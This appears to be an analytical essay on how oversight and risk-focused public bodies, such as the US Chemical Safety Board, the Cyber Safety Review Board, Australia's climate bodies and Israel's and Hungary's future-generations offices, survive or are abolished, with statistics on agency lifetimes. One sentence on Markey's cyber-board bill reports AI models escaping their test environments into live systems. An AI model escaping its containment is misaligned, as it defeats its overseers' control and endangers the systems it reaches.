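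Neither chamber's spending committee agreed to this. The House committee voted for $8.2 million and the Senate committee for $14.4 million, and the final bill gave the board $14 million. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that the bill passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026. Those majorities are weak evidence of the board's own popularity, because the bill also funded several much larger agencies. The board's opponents had to accept its survival along with the rest of the bill, much as OTA's supporters had to accept that agency's closure in 1995. In both cases, the outcome depended on the small group of legislators who decided what went into the bill.

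The administration tried again in April 2026, and a House subcommittee again settled on about $8.2 million, a cut of more than 41%. On 26 May, a tank holding 900,000 gallons of a caustic liquid collapsed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 workers. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat who represents Longview, sat on the full House committee. Eight days after the accident, it adopted her amendment restoring the board's funding to $14 million, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). The timing suggests that the disaster changed some votes, but the board might have recovered the money anyway. Congress had also rescued it the year before, when the House committee started from the same low figure.

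### Who defended the board

Patty Murray of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, claims much of the credit for the rescue in fiscal 2026. Former board members, worker advocates and safety researchers also argued for the money. Some support came from people who work with industry. The Institute of Hazardous Materials Management, which certifies people who handle dangerous substances, says in its *Chemical Safety Board Funding* (2026) that it lobbied both chambers alongside many other organisations.

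Companies have reasons to want such a board. An explosion can cost them far more than the board's annual budget, and a published investigation lets them learn from a competitor's accident. The board cannot fine them, but it sometimes asks for rules that industry may not want. In November 2026 it called for standards and federal regulations requiring equipment that can shut off a leak from a safe distance. It had earlier called the administration's plan to loosen accident-prevention rules "a significant step backwards". Either position could antagonize people who want less regulation, and it is unclear how much this influenced the White House.

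The administration justified its plan to close the board by saying that it "duplicates substantial capabilities" of the EPA and OSHA, as quoted in Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*. Defenders replied that those agencies look for violations. Marty Cohen, an occupational health researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) that preventing another accident may require knowing more than which regulations a company broke.

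The Longview case offers evidence for both sides. In August 2026 the board revealed that contractors had warned the mill at least three times in ten months that the tank's walls had become dangerously thin. KNKX's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026) describes a separate investigation, published in November by Washington State's labour regulator, which found that the company had known since August 2025 that the tank was unfit for use and alleged 75 safety violations. The two inquiries overlapped, as the White House would expect. But the board published the warnings three months earlier, while the state was still building a case for penalties that the company plans to contest. A state with a less capable regulator would depend more on the board.

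### Operating, with two members

The Chemical Safety Board was still operating in late 2026. It had eight investigations open in June besides Longview, and it released new safety videos that autumn. Its funding was less secure, because the stopgap law that kept federal agencies running lasted only until 11 December, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish its version of the full-year bill until 12 November.

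Three of the board's five seats were vacant in June. The chairperson, Steve Owens, and one other member, Sylvia Johnson, were still speaking for the board in the autumn. The board had 42 staff in September 2025, when a hiring freeze was keeping technical posts empty, and it is unclear how many were investigators. The board says vacancies have not stopped its core work, but its inspector general lists the lack of a full board as a management challenge.

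That challenge will become more serious in early 2027, when the five-year terms that Owens and Johnson began in February 2022 run out. The founding law has no provision for members to stay on until they are replaced. Congress can refuse to close the board, but it cannot nominate members. Unless the president nominates successors and the Senate confirms them, the board could have money, staff and a statute but nobody able to approve a report.

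### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, after Russian hackers had entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board. The department launched it in February 2022 with 15 members, who were senior federal officials and security specialists from companies. All of them had other jobs. The board had no power to compel evidence, and the order let the secretary decide every two years whether to renew it.

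The board's first report, in July 2022, examined a flaw in Log4j, free code built into a vast number of programs, and warned that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or more. The second, in August 2023, explained how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, had broken into well-defended companies, partly by taking over employees' phone numbers to intercept login codes. Biden's order had told the board to start with SolarWinds, but the board never published a review of it. The department chose Log4j instead, which shows how much control it had over the agenda.

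The third report was much tougher. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to confirm users' identities. They used it to forge credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including messages in the account of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, published in April 2024, that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key, and had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that June that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

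So a part-time board without legal powers could produce a severe and influential report on one of the government's largest suppliers. But Microsoft had chosen to cooperate, and another company might not have. The board's membership also raised doubts, because the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft. Another member took her place for that review, but a board drawn from a small industry will face the same problem in almost every case.

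In late 2024 the board began examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies and collected call records and some conversations. The targets included the phones of Trump and his running mate, JD Vance. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including the board's. He wrote in his memo that the aim was to eliminate the misuse of resources and ensure that the department's activities put national security first. Dismissed members could apply to return.

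The memo covered every advisory committee, so it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to stop the Salt Typhoon inquiry or protect a company. Trump did have a history with one board member, Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency until Trump fired him in 2020 for vouching for that year's election. Whatever the motive, the inquiry stopped, and the board seems to have published nothing since.

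### How much the statute explains

The law explains each board's fate well. Huffman needed nobody's consent, whereas the White House had to ask Congress to close the Chemical Safety Board, and Congress refused. If the chemical board had existed only by presidential order, Trump could have ended it himself in 2017. He repeated the request every year until he left office, so the statute almost certainly prevented the board's closure.

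It is much less certain that a statute would have saved the cyber board. The chemical board still needed Congress to fund it each year, and several things besides its legal basis helped it get that funding. By 2025 it had operated for 27 years, while the cyber board had lasted less than three. The chemical board's full-time staff had open cases, so closing it would have halted investigations that particular towns were waiting for. Chemical accidents kill people in identifiable places, whose representatives can demand answers, whereas a stolen signing key harms people across the country, most of whom never find out. The cyber board also had no budget line of its own for a sympathetic legislator to restore.

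The effect of political salience is harder to judge. The cyber board was investigating an attack on the incoming president's phone, and one might have expected that to protect it. Critics had a reasonable case for changing the board's membership because of conflicts of interest, but the department did not mention those conflicts when it dismissed all the members. With only two boards and so many differences between them, it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed.

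### Two bills for a permanent cyber board

In November 2026 Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board by statute. The board would establish the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks that use AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. ExecutiveGov reports that the board could not regulate, enforce rules or assign legal liability, and could open a case only if a majority of its members voted to do so. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* adds that the bill contains rules on membership, conflicts of interest and access to information, all weak points of the old board.

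A president could not abolish this board by memo. However, the bill would place it inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed the last board. By May 2026 CISA had about 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. A board that depends on its parent agency for staff and money could shrink without any public vote, whereas every proposal to close the Chemical Safety Board has appeared in the president's budget, where its defenders could see it. Placing the board in CISA also has advantages, because CISA already receives reports of attacks and employs people who understand them. A new independent agency would have to build up both, as the chemical board did over many years.

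In September, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a board closer to the chemical board. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings, and would collect anonymous reports of near-misses. The bill followed several incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and reached live computer systems. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* notes that AI companies largely investigate such breaches themselves, which critics regard as a conflict of interest.

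Markey's board would be harder for a department to control and better able to deal with an uncooperative company. But the president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, so its seats could stay empty as the chemical board's have. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first. Luttrell did not seek re-election, so he will not be able to reintroduce his in the next Congress.

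## Climate and future-generations bodies in Australia, Israel and Hungary

All the cases so far come from the United States, where Congress can refuse to close a body that the president wants to abolish. A parliamentary government with a working majority should find it much easier to close one, and the cases of Israel and Hungary, whose parliaments have only one chamber, support this. In Australia, however, repealing an act also requires the consent of the Senate, which the government often does not control.

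Australia also offers something close to a natural experiment, because in September 2013 a new government set out to close three climate bodies, only one of which lacked a founding act. The government closed that one in a day. The Senate refused to let it abolish the other two, but one of them still shrank to five employees, while the other grew.

### One election, three climate bodies

Julia Gillard's Labor government had created all three. The Climate Commission was a panel of experts, led by the scientist Tim Flannery, that explained climate change to the public from 2011. Ministers had set it up without legislation. The Climate Change Authority, which opened in July 2012 under its own act, advised on targets for cutting emissions and reviewed climate laws. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC) also had its own act. It was a state-owned lender to renewable-energy and energy-saving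 projects, so it is a risk-focused body only in a loose sense.

Tony Abbott's conservative Coalition won the election of 7 September 2013 after promising to abolish Labor's carbon tax and related bodies. The new ministers took office on 18 September. Eco-Business' *Abbott shuts down Climate Commission* reports that the environment minister, Greg Hunt, telephoned Flannery at ten the next morning to tell him that the commission no longer existed. According to *Australian PM abolishes climate watchdog* (2013), Hunt said the environment department would take over the commission's work, avoiding duplication and saving A$1.6 million a year. American officials made a similar argument against OTA and the Chemical Safety Board, but they had to persuade Congress.

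Abbott needed the Senate's approval to abolish the other two bodies, but Labor and the Greens together held a majority there until the end of June 2014. The Senate rejected the bill to abolish the CEFC on 10 December 2013. EcoNews' *CEFC survives govt’s carbon repeal moves* reports that the debate lasted more than ten hours. Parliament of Australia's *Bills discharged from the Senate Notice Paper* dates the rejection of the Climate Change Authority bill to 3 March 2014, and Regfollower gives the vote as 38 to 32. On 18 June 2014 the Greens forced a second vote on the CEFC, which the government lost by 35 to 28.

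The Coalition had campaigned openly on closing the CEFC, and Hockey and Cormann (2014), the treasurer and the finance minister, complained with some justification that the Senate had twice ignored a policy that voters had endorsed. But Australians elect their senators too. Abbott, the prime minister, could also have sought an election for both houses, which the constitution allows once the Senate has refused a bill twice, at least three months apart, but he did not.

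After new senators took their seats in July 2014, the government needed votes from six of the eight senators outside the Coalition, Labor and the Greens. Several of the eight followed Clive Palmer, a mining businessman with his own party. Palmer's senators helped to repeal the carbon tax that month but would not vote to abolish the CEFC. The second bill to abolish the authority passed the lower house on 26 June and reached a Senate debate on 10 July, but went no further before it lapsed in April 2016, according to Parliament of Australia's *Climate Change Authority (Abolition) Bill 2013* (2014). The two bodies survived because a handful of senators were willing to end the tax but keep the institutions.

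This is a closer comparison than the one between the two American investigation boards, because the same ministers attacked all three bodies after the same election. There is therefore little doubt about why the commission closed first. But if the Coalition had controlled the Senate, the other two bodies' founding acts would have delayed their closure by only a few months.

### The authority: saved but starved

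The Senate could protect the authority's act but not its staff, because the authority's money came from the bills that fund the government's ordinary annual services. Under the Australian constitution, senators may not amend these bills. They can only reject one outright, and few would do that for the sake of one small agency.

Much of the damage came from the threat of closure. The authority had 32 employees according to its 2012–13 annual report and 18 in June 2014. Parliament of Australia's *Review of departments and selected agencies* quotes the chair, Bernie Fraser, who blamed the government's "oft-repeated declarations" that it would abolish the authority. By the time he wrote, about a dozen staff remained and four of the nine members had resigned. The government did not have to dismiss those who left, because people with other options will leave an office that ministers keep promising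 to shut. The most employable will probably go first.

The government moved the Climate Change Authority from Melbourne to Canberra in 2016, and by 10 October it had five employees, including an acting chief executive who had held the post since April 2015. Staffing recovered to nine by February 2017. The authority's *Annual Report 2016–17* (2017) records an appropriation of about A$2.6 million, with funding only until June 2018 and four of nine seats vacant. It also records that government policy was still to wind the authority up.

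The founding act barred the minister from directing the content of the authority's reviews, but it let the minister choose who would write them. In October 2015, a month after Malcolm Turnbull replaced Abbott as prime minister, the government appointed five members on one day. Wendy Craik became chair, and the other four included a former National Party transport minister and the head of a business lobby. Two of the members appointed under Labor, Clive Hamilton and John Quiggin, resigned in early 2017 over reports they considered compromised. That is their side of the story, and a government is entitled to appoint people who share more of its views.

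The authority kept publishing. In February 2014 it recommended cutting emissions to 15% below their 2000 level by 2020, but the government kept its official target of a 5% cut. When the government needed advice on a 2030 target, it set up a committee in the prime minister's department, according to RenewEconomy's *Ignored by government, shrunk by resignations*. The authority restated its own advice, but no law obliged ministers to follow it.

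Australia's national preventive-health agency fared worse. The government announced its closure in the May 2014 budget and had moved its work into the health department by the middle of the year. The Senate refused to abolish the agency on 25 November, so the act establishing it stayed in force, though very little of the agency remained.

### The bank with its own money

The CEFC's founding law credited A$2 billion to a special account every July from 2013 to 2017, as CEFC (2013) told a Senate committee. This funding did not depend on annual votes, so the government had to change the law to stop it.

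The government tried persuasion first. According to RenewEconomy's *Coalition faces legal battle to stop CEFC’s green investments*, the treasurer, Joe Hockey, wrote to the corporation's board days after the election asking it to make no new investments, and environmental groups sought legal advice on whether a minister could stop it from investing. The corporation replied that its act gave it a positive duty to invest, a position it repeated in CEFC's *The future of the Clean Energy Finance Corporation* (2014). After the second Senate vote, the government told the CEFC to prepare its accounts as if it would stop lending that December and close the following June. The CEFC did so but continued to lend.

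The corporation also made money, which complicated the case for closing it. By August 2013 its investments yielded an average of 7.33%, compared with 3.11% on five-year government bonds. The government itself estimated that abolition would worsen its cash position by A$83.1 million over four years, because it would lose the interest (Pyburne and Chowns 2013, *Bills Digest no. 30 2013–14*).

On a second accounting measure, the fiscal balance, abolition appeared to save A$706.1 million. The difference comes mainly from how the government records below-market loans. When the CEFC makes one, the accounts charge the value of the discount at the start, although no cash leaves the budget for it. Ending the lending would end these charges. The CEFC replied that the charges would reverse in later years and that, without them, abolition would worsen the fiscal balance by A$210.9 million. Neither of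 the government's estimates included the cost of closing the corporation or the interest the government would save by borrowing less to fund it. The interest savings could have offset some or all of the cash loss. Still, nobody could present the closure as a plain saving, the way Hunt had presented the Climate Commission's closure.

Ministers also objected that the state should not borrow to run a bank that competed with private lenders. That objection applies even to a profitable bank. The CEFC pointed out that private investors had put in A$2.90 for every dollar it lent, but some of them might have financed the same projects without it.

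By the Turnbull government's second budget, the two surviving bodies had very different prospects. RenewEconomy's *Budget papers reveal jobs to grow at CEFC* reports that the corporation expected to grow from 80 employees to 101 and paid its running costs from its own revenue, while the authority again had no funding beyond the coming year. Coalition politicians had once called the CEFC a "giant green hedge fund" but were now claiming it as a national success.

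| | Climate Commission | Climate Change Authority | CEFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Act of 2011 | Act of 2012 |
| Money | About A$1.6 million a year | Annual budget, A$2.6 million in 2016–17 | A$10 billion in instalments fixed by law, plus returns |
| After the 2013 election | Closed within a day of the new government taking office | From 32 staff to five in October 2016 | Continued lending and later added staff |
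| Later | Became a charity | Labor restored its funding in 2022 | Kept operating with a wider purpose |

The CEFC's independent funding gave it less protection against changes to its task. Its act let ministers issue an investment mandate, and in 2015 they drafted one that demanded a much higher return without any more risk. The board replied that this would be hard to achieve in any market and was "likely to prove to be inconsistent" with the purpose of the act (CEFC (2015)). Under Turnbull, ministers added programmes for innovation, cities and the Great Barrier Reef. The CEFC could accept these, but ministers still controlled where the money went.

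It is also hard to say how much of the difference between the authority and the corporation came from money. The CEFC had borrowers, including farmers and manufacturers, and John Madigan, a senator from outside the main parties, defended it because it lowered their costs. The authority produced reports and had no borrowers. Most risk-focused bodies could not copy the CEFC's arrangement, since a pandemic office or an accident investigator has nothing to invest in and little to sell.

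### Two ways back

Within a week of the Climate Commission's abolition, its former members relaunched it outside government as the Climate Council. *Donors help reopen axed Australian climate watchdog* (2013) describes the relaunch, on 24 September 2013, as a non-profit that would keep explaining climate science to the public. Three days later it had almost A$1 million in donations, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Climate Council Set to Reach $1M in Donations* (2013). The Climate Council's *2015-2016 Annual Report* calls this the largest crowdfunding campaign in Australia's history and shows that the council still relied on public support.

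In one sense, abolition failed. The people and much of the work survived, and Flannery could now criticise the government without being its employee. But the council no longer had official standing, and few bodies could follow its example. The commission was cheap to run and well known, and its work was mostly talking to the public. Donors could pay for that work, but they could not have given a charity the authority's right to review legislation.

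The authority recovered only after Labor returned to power in May 2022. The new government's October budget gave the authority an extra A$42.6 million over four years, according to the Climate Change Authority (2022). That averages more than A$10 million a year, about four times the authority's entire appropriation for 2016–17. The government also filled three seats on the authority. In 2024 it chose a chair from outside its own party, Matt Kean, a former Liberal treasurer of New South Wales.

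The old act spared Labor the work of founding a new agency and kept a small staff who knew the subject. But Labor passed a new climate law in 2022 anyway and could probably have created an authority in the same bill. The act preserved an agency that Labor could fund, but it didn't secure the funding. OTA's statute also remains in force, and its supporters have not yet won enough votes to fund it.

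### Israel's power to delay

Israel went further than Australia by giving a future-generations body a role in lawmaking. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations by amending the law that governs the Knesset's own work. An ad hoc committee of Knesset members chose Shlomo Shoham as commissioner, and the Speaker appointed him. Shoham was a former judge who had been legal adviser to a Knesset committee. His remit covered the environment, natural resources, science and other fields, but not defence or foreign affairs.

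Shoham could demand information from government bodies and give his opinion on bills that would affect future generations. The Knesset (2016) adds that the commission could initiate bills. Its strongest power was that Knesset committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. A government that needs a bill passed before the budget or the end of a session may prefer to change a clause rather than wait. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* reports the view of the World Future Council, which campaigns for such institutions, that this amounted to an informal veto. Campaigners may overstate this power, since Shoham could not stop a bill if a majority was prepared to wait.

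The commission closed after one term because the Knesset did not appoint a successor when Shoham's five years as commissioner ended in 2006. Members complained that it cost too much and had "too much authority to interfere in their work", according to an account by the researcher Na'ama Teschner, quoted by FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainability. One member objected that the commission did not separate facts from moral judgments and was "depriving us of our role".

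The commission's admirers tend to give that last objection too little weight. The argument for giving future generations a representative is that they cannot vote, but they also cannot correct him if he misreads their interests, or remove him, whereas legislators answer to voters. Shoham could only advise and delay, though, and the Knesset always had the final vote.

The empty post stayed in the law for some years, until the Knesset repealed the provisions, apparently in 2010. The repeal changed little in practice because the post was already vacant. The American pandemic office also lost its staff while its statute remained in force, but in that case Congress had created the posts and the president left them empty. In Israel, the commission slowed down the same legislators who had created it, and their single chamber could leave it vacant and then repeal it.

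### Hungary's merged ombudsman

Hungary gave its office more legal power. After years of campaigning by environmental groups, parliament created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, the following year. He could open investigations on his own authority, see official documents and comment on draft laws. He could also call on anyone damaging the environment to stop, and go to court if they refused.

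In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution without the opposition. They adopted one a year later. From January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the separate ombudsmen, with one deputy for future generations and another for national minorities. Fülöp became a deputy and left the post later that year.

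The deputy still monitors how authorities treat the interests of future generations, comments on proposed laws, issues public warnings and takes part in the commissioner's investigations. The deputy can propose an investigation or a challenge in the Constitutional Court, but the commissioner decides whether to start one. Fülöp had not needed anyone's permission. The arrangement can work well enough under a commissioner who cares about the environment, but one who has other priorities or wants to avoid conflict with the government can ignore the deputy's proposals.

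The new constitution weakened the office but strengthened the principle behind it. It obliges the state and everyone else to protect natural resources for future generations, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on that duty to stop a law that would have let people drill certain wells without a permit. The country's president, not the ombudsman, brought the case.

European Union law required Hungary to have an independent data-protection authority, another of the merged offices. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken that law by ending its data-protection commissioner's term early, though the ruling did not restore him to the post. No comparable European rule protected the ombudsman for future generations, so Fülöp's supporters had no similar legal route.

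### Do strong powers invite abolition?

Israel is the best evidence that strong powers can put a future-generations body at risk. Its commission irritated the people who could abolish it, and they gave its power as one of their reasons for doing so. *Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2021), a chapter on the commission in a book of national case studies, reports that it operated for five years. A weaker commission might have lasted longer, although the Knesset might still have abolished it for its cost alone.

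Hungary is probably not a second example, because the government merged the minorities ombudsman's office at the same time as Fülöp's. His powers may have made his office less welcome, but the government would probably have merged it anyway. The merger was part of a much larger rewriting of the constitution by a party that also curbed the Constitutional Court.

The Australian cases suggest that power does not, in any simple way, make a body more likely to be abolished. The Climate Commission could only talk, and it was the first to be abolished. The CEFC had A$10 billion and a legal duty to spend it, and it survived in the best condition. OTA was also abolished, although it could not even recommend a policy.

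A body's fate seems to depend on whom its power affects. Shoham's commission took time from legislators, who could abolish it. The CEFC lent to businesses, which had reasons to want more loans. A body that can obstruct the legislature that created it needs someone else to protect it, and there may be no one to do so if the legislature has only one chamber.

An advisory body without power can be ignored, as the Climate Change Authority was when it advised ministers on targets. The Australian Government's *Climate Change Act 2022* (2022) gives the authority more influence, but no power to delay a bill. The authority now advises on the minister's annual climate statement to parliament. According to the letter that opens the Climate Change Authority's *2024 Annual Progress Report* (2024), it must publish this advice, and parliament must receive it no later than the day the minister presents the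 statement. Ministers can therefore reject the advice but can't keep it secret.

In September 2025 the government adopted the authority's recommended 2035 target, a cut of 62% to 70% from 2005 levels. This was a much better reception than the authority got in 2014, but it came from Labor, the party that had founded the authority and funded its revival. Labor has governed throughout the life of the 2022 Act, so the duty to publish has not yet been tested under a government that does not want the advice.

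## How long government agencies last

Political scientists have recorded what became of large numbers of government agencies. In their data, the chance that an American agency ends in a given year ranges from about 0.3% to nearly 4%. After eight years, 97 of every 100 agencies would still be open at the lower rate, and 74 at the higher rate.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

The hazard rate is the chance that an agency that exists at the start of a year will end during that year. At a hazard rate of 4%, four of 100 new agencies end in the first year, 4% of the remaining 96 end in the second, and about two-thirds are left after ten years. The share that still exists after t years is the survival function, S(t). If the hazard rate λ is constant, S(t) = exp(−λt). We can then calculate the hazard rate from the share that survived t years, using λ = −ln S(t) / t.

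Every study ends while many of its agencies are still open. If an agency founded in 1990 was still open when a study ended in 1997, we know only that it lasted at least seven years. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out would make agencies look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose one agency closed after 4 years, while two others are still open after 8 and 13. The only completed lifetime is 4 years, but the three agencies were open for a total of 25 years with one closure, which gives a closure rate, or hazard, of 4% a year.

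The answer also depends on what counts as a death. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, relies on the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory that lists discontinued agencies. He doesn't count an agency as dead if it only changed its name or moved intact to another department, but he does if it lost its name, location and old set of functions, even if most of its staff carried on elsewhere. By this rule OTA died in 1995, while FEMA's move into the Department of Homeland Security would probably count as survival because it kept its name.

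Some of these deaths occurred while the government was expanding the work involved. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, gives the example of the Drug Enforcement Administration, which replaced four narcotics agencies as the government expanded its work against drugs. The data count this as four deaths. Lewis argues that it would be difficult to separate hostile closures from friendly ones, since people who wanted less drug enforcement surely saw the change as a defeat. He also notes that when an agency ends, other agencies almost always take over its functions. His figures therefore measure how long an organisation lasts, and its work often lasts longer.

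### Kaufman's survivors and Lewis's casualties

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, tested the common belief that agencies hardly ever die by comparing the organisations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973. Of the 175 organisations present in 1923, 148 (84.6%) still existed fifty years later. Assuming a constant hazard, the annual rate of disappearance was about 0.33% (−ln(148/175)/50). At that rate, half of a group of agencies would disappear in about two centuries.

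Lewis's 2002 study covers 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, from cabinet departments to large offices. It leaves out advisory commissions, research institutions and anything too small to appear in the manual. By the end of 1997, 251 of the agencies had ended. That is 59%, the figure given in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study, though the study itself gives 62%. Over a combined 6,550 years of observation, the agencies ended at an average rate of 251/6,550, or 3.8% a year. This is more than eleven times Kaufman's rate. At 3.8% a year, half of a group of agencies would end in 18 years.

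An average hazard hides differences between agencies and between stages of their lives. In his 2004 article, Lewis fitted a curve that allows for both, using nearly the same data (423 agencies, of which 250 had ended). The curve assumes that the logarithms of agencies' lifetimes follow a bell-shaped distribution, which gives

S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is 1.39, and μ depends on the agency's characteristics. For a permanent agency created by executive action, with none of the other features in his model, μ is 2.26. Creating the same agency by statute raises μ to 2.75. The last two columns of the table use these values, and the other two apply the constant-hazard formula.

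| Years since creation | Kaufman, constant 0.33% | Lewis 2002, constant 3.8% | Lewis 2004, executive-created | Lewis 2004, statutory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 86% | 74% | 84% |
| 8 | 97% | 74% | 55% | 69% |
| 12 | 96% | 63% | 44% | 58% |

Over the first eight years, the curve for the executive-created agency is equivalent to a constant termination rate of 7.4% a year, and the curve for the statutory agency to 4.7%. Both rates exceed the 3.8% average because that average includes older and better-protected agencies. The early figures may be slightly too high, because similar curves fitted to much the same data tend to predict too many early terminations.

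Kaufman's method explains part of the gap between his results and Lewis's. He compared two snapshots, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1940 appears in neither. If agencies created in 1940 had faced Lewis's average hazard, 72% of them would have closed before the second snapshot. Kaufman's first snapshot also included only agencies that had survived to 1923, many of them already well established. His 0.33% rate is therefore a reasonable estimate for established departmental bureaus of that era, but a poor guide to a new agency's prospects.

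Age cannot explain the whole gap, however. A statutory agency that has lasted fifty years still has a hazard of about 2% a year on Lewis's 2004 curve, six times Kaufman's figure. Kaufman covered only executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent ones. Lewis also counts many mergers and reorganisations as deaths, and a narrower definition would lower his rate. Agencies created after 1946 may also be less durable than earlier ones, partly because fewer of them have a statutory basis. The published figures do not show how much each difference contributes.

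Lewis's rate is the better starting point for a new American agency because his data follow agencies from their creation. However, the rate includes reorganisations that no opponent of the agency wanted.

### When the other party takes over

Lewis's 2002 study used a proportional-hazards model to estimate how much each circumstance multiplies an agency's risk of ending in a given year. The risk was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the one in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, presumably because a divided government is more likely to include someone willing to defend the agency. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, though Kaufman had found no difference between the two.

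Agencies were in the greatest danger when control of the whole government passed from one party to the other. Lewis puts the increase in hazard at 236%, apparently by adding the separate percentages. Effects in this kind of model multiply, so his coefficients imply a hazard almost five times that of an agency under divided government with no change of party. He also estimates that agencies facing such a reversal were about 20% less likely to survive ten years.

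That estimate depends on very few episodes. Between 1946 and 1997, Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress only in 1953 and 1954. A complete reversal could therefore affect only agencies that Democrats had created before 1953 and those that Republicans created in those two years. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is much less certain than it appears. The White House pandemic office, which a Democratic Congress and president created in 2022, faced this kind of reversal in January 2025.

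In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell found a similar pattern among federal domestic programmes. A programme was more likely to end when the party make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that enacted it. The evidence is useful because a programme can end while its agency carries on, as happened with Project Impact at FEMA. The finding also makes it harder to dismiss Lewis's result as a product of how he counted reorganisations.

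### Young agencies and budget deficits

One old theory holds that agencies become safer as they age, because they gain clients and allies. If this were the only effect, an agency's risk of being terminated would be highest at the start and fall from then on. Another theory predicts that the risk rises with age, because the coalition that founds an agency protects it at first but breaks up over the years.

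Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern. In their model, politicians cannot directly observe whether a new agency is competent and loyal, so they learn from occasional scandals and failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians have reason to wait for more evidence. The hazard of closure should therefore start low, rise as bad news accumulates about the worst agencies, and fall once politicians have closed most of those.

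They tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, after removing those intended to be temporary. Of these, 227 had ended by 1997. The hazard did rise and then fall, even when the model controlled for whether an agency's opponents had come to power. The timing of the peak is less clear. The article's abstract puts it at five years and its conclusion at twelve, and different versions of the model give peaks between those ages. A version that estimates each year separately has peaks of similar height in the second and fifth years.

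Age probably protects an agency eventually, but it is less certain that the first year is especially safe. In the year-by-year version of the analysis, the odds of ending were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but this difference was only just significant at the 10% level. The risk of ending in several years between the ninth and the sixteenth was more clearly below that in the fifth.

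Carpenter and Lewis found fewer agency closures when the federal budget was in deficit, even though politicians usually say that closing an agency will save money. An increase of $100 billion in the budget balance, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a roughly 50% higher hazard of closure. They argue that closing an agency costs money at first because the government has to pay severance, move programmes to new offices and often buy off the agency's supporters with spending elsewhere. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, told Congress in 1996 that most of her department's work would continue if Congress abolished the department. She cited an earlier Congressional Budget Office study that had found savings of only $3.5 million, all from eliminating her own office and its staff.

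This finding is weaker than the one on political turnover. When Carpenter and Lewis added the number of agencies created each year to their model, the effect of the deficit shrank, and in one version it was no longer statistically significant. Some closures in surplus years may have made room for larger new agencies. The biggest deficit in their data was about $310 billion in 1995 dollars, far below recent American deficits, so the result may not apply to them.

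OTA closed during a budget deficit and under a divided government, both conditions in which the model would predict a lower risk. But the new majority could close OTA through Congress's own budget, and the closure had a symbolic value that the model does not measure.

### Agencies that Congress insulated

Lewis's 2004 article examines features that limit a president's control over an agency: creation by statute, fixed terms for its leaders, rules requiring members from both parties, exemption from the reorganisation plans that presidents could submit until 1984, and freedom from the usual budget review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The table shows each feature's effect on an agency's median lifetime, calculated from his coefficients with the other features held constant.

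| Feature | Median lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Created by statute | 1.6 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 |
| Party-balance rule | 3.2 |
| Outside normal White House budget review | 4.1 |
| Exempt from reorganisation plans | 11.6 |
| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 |

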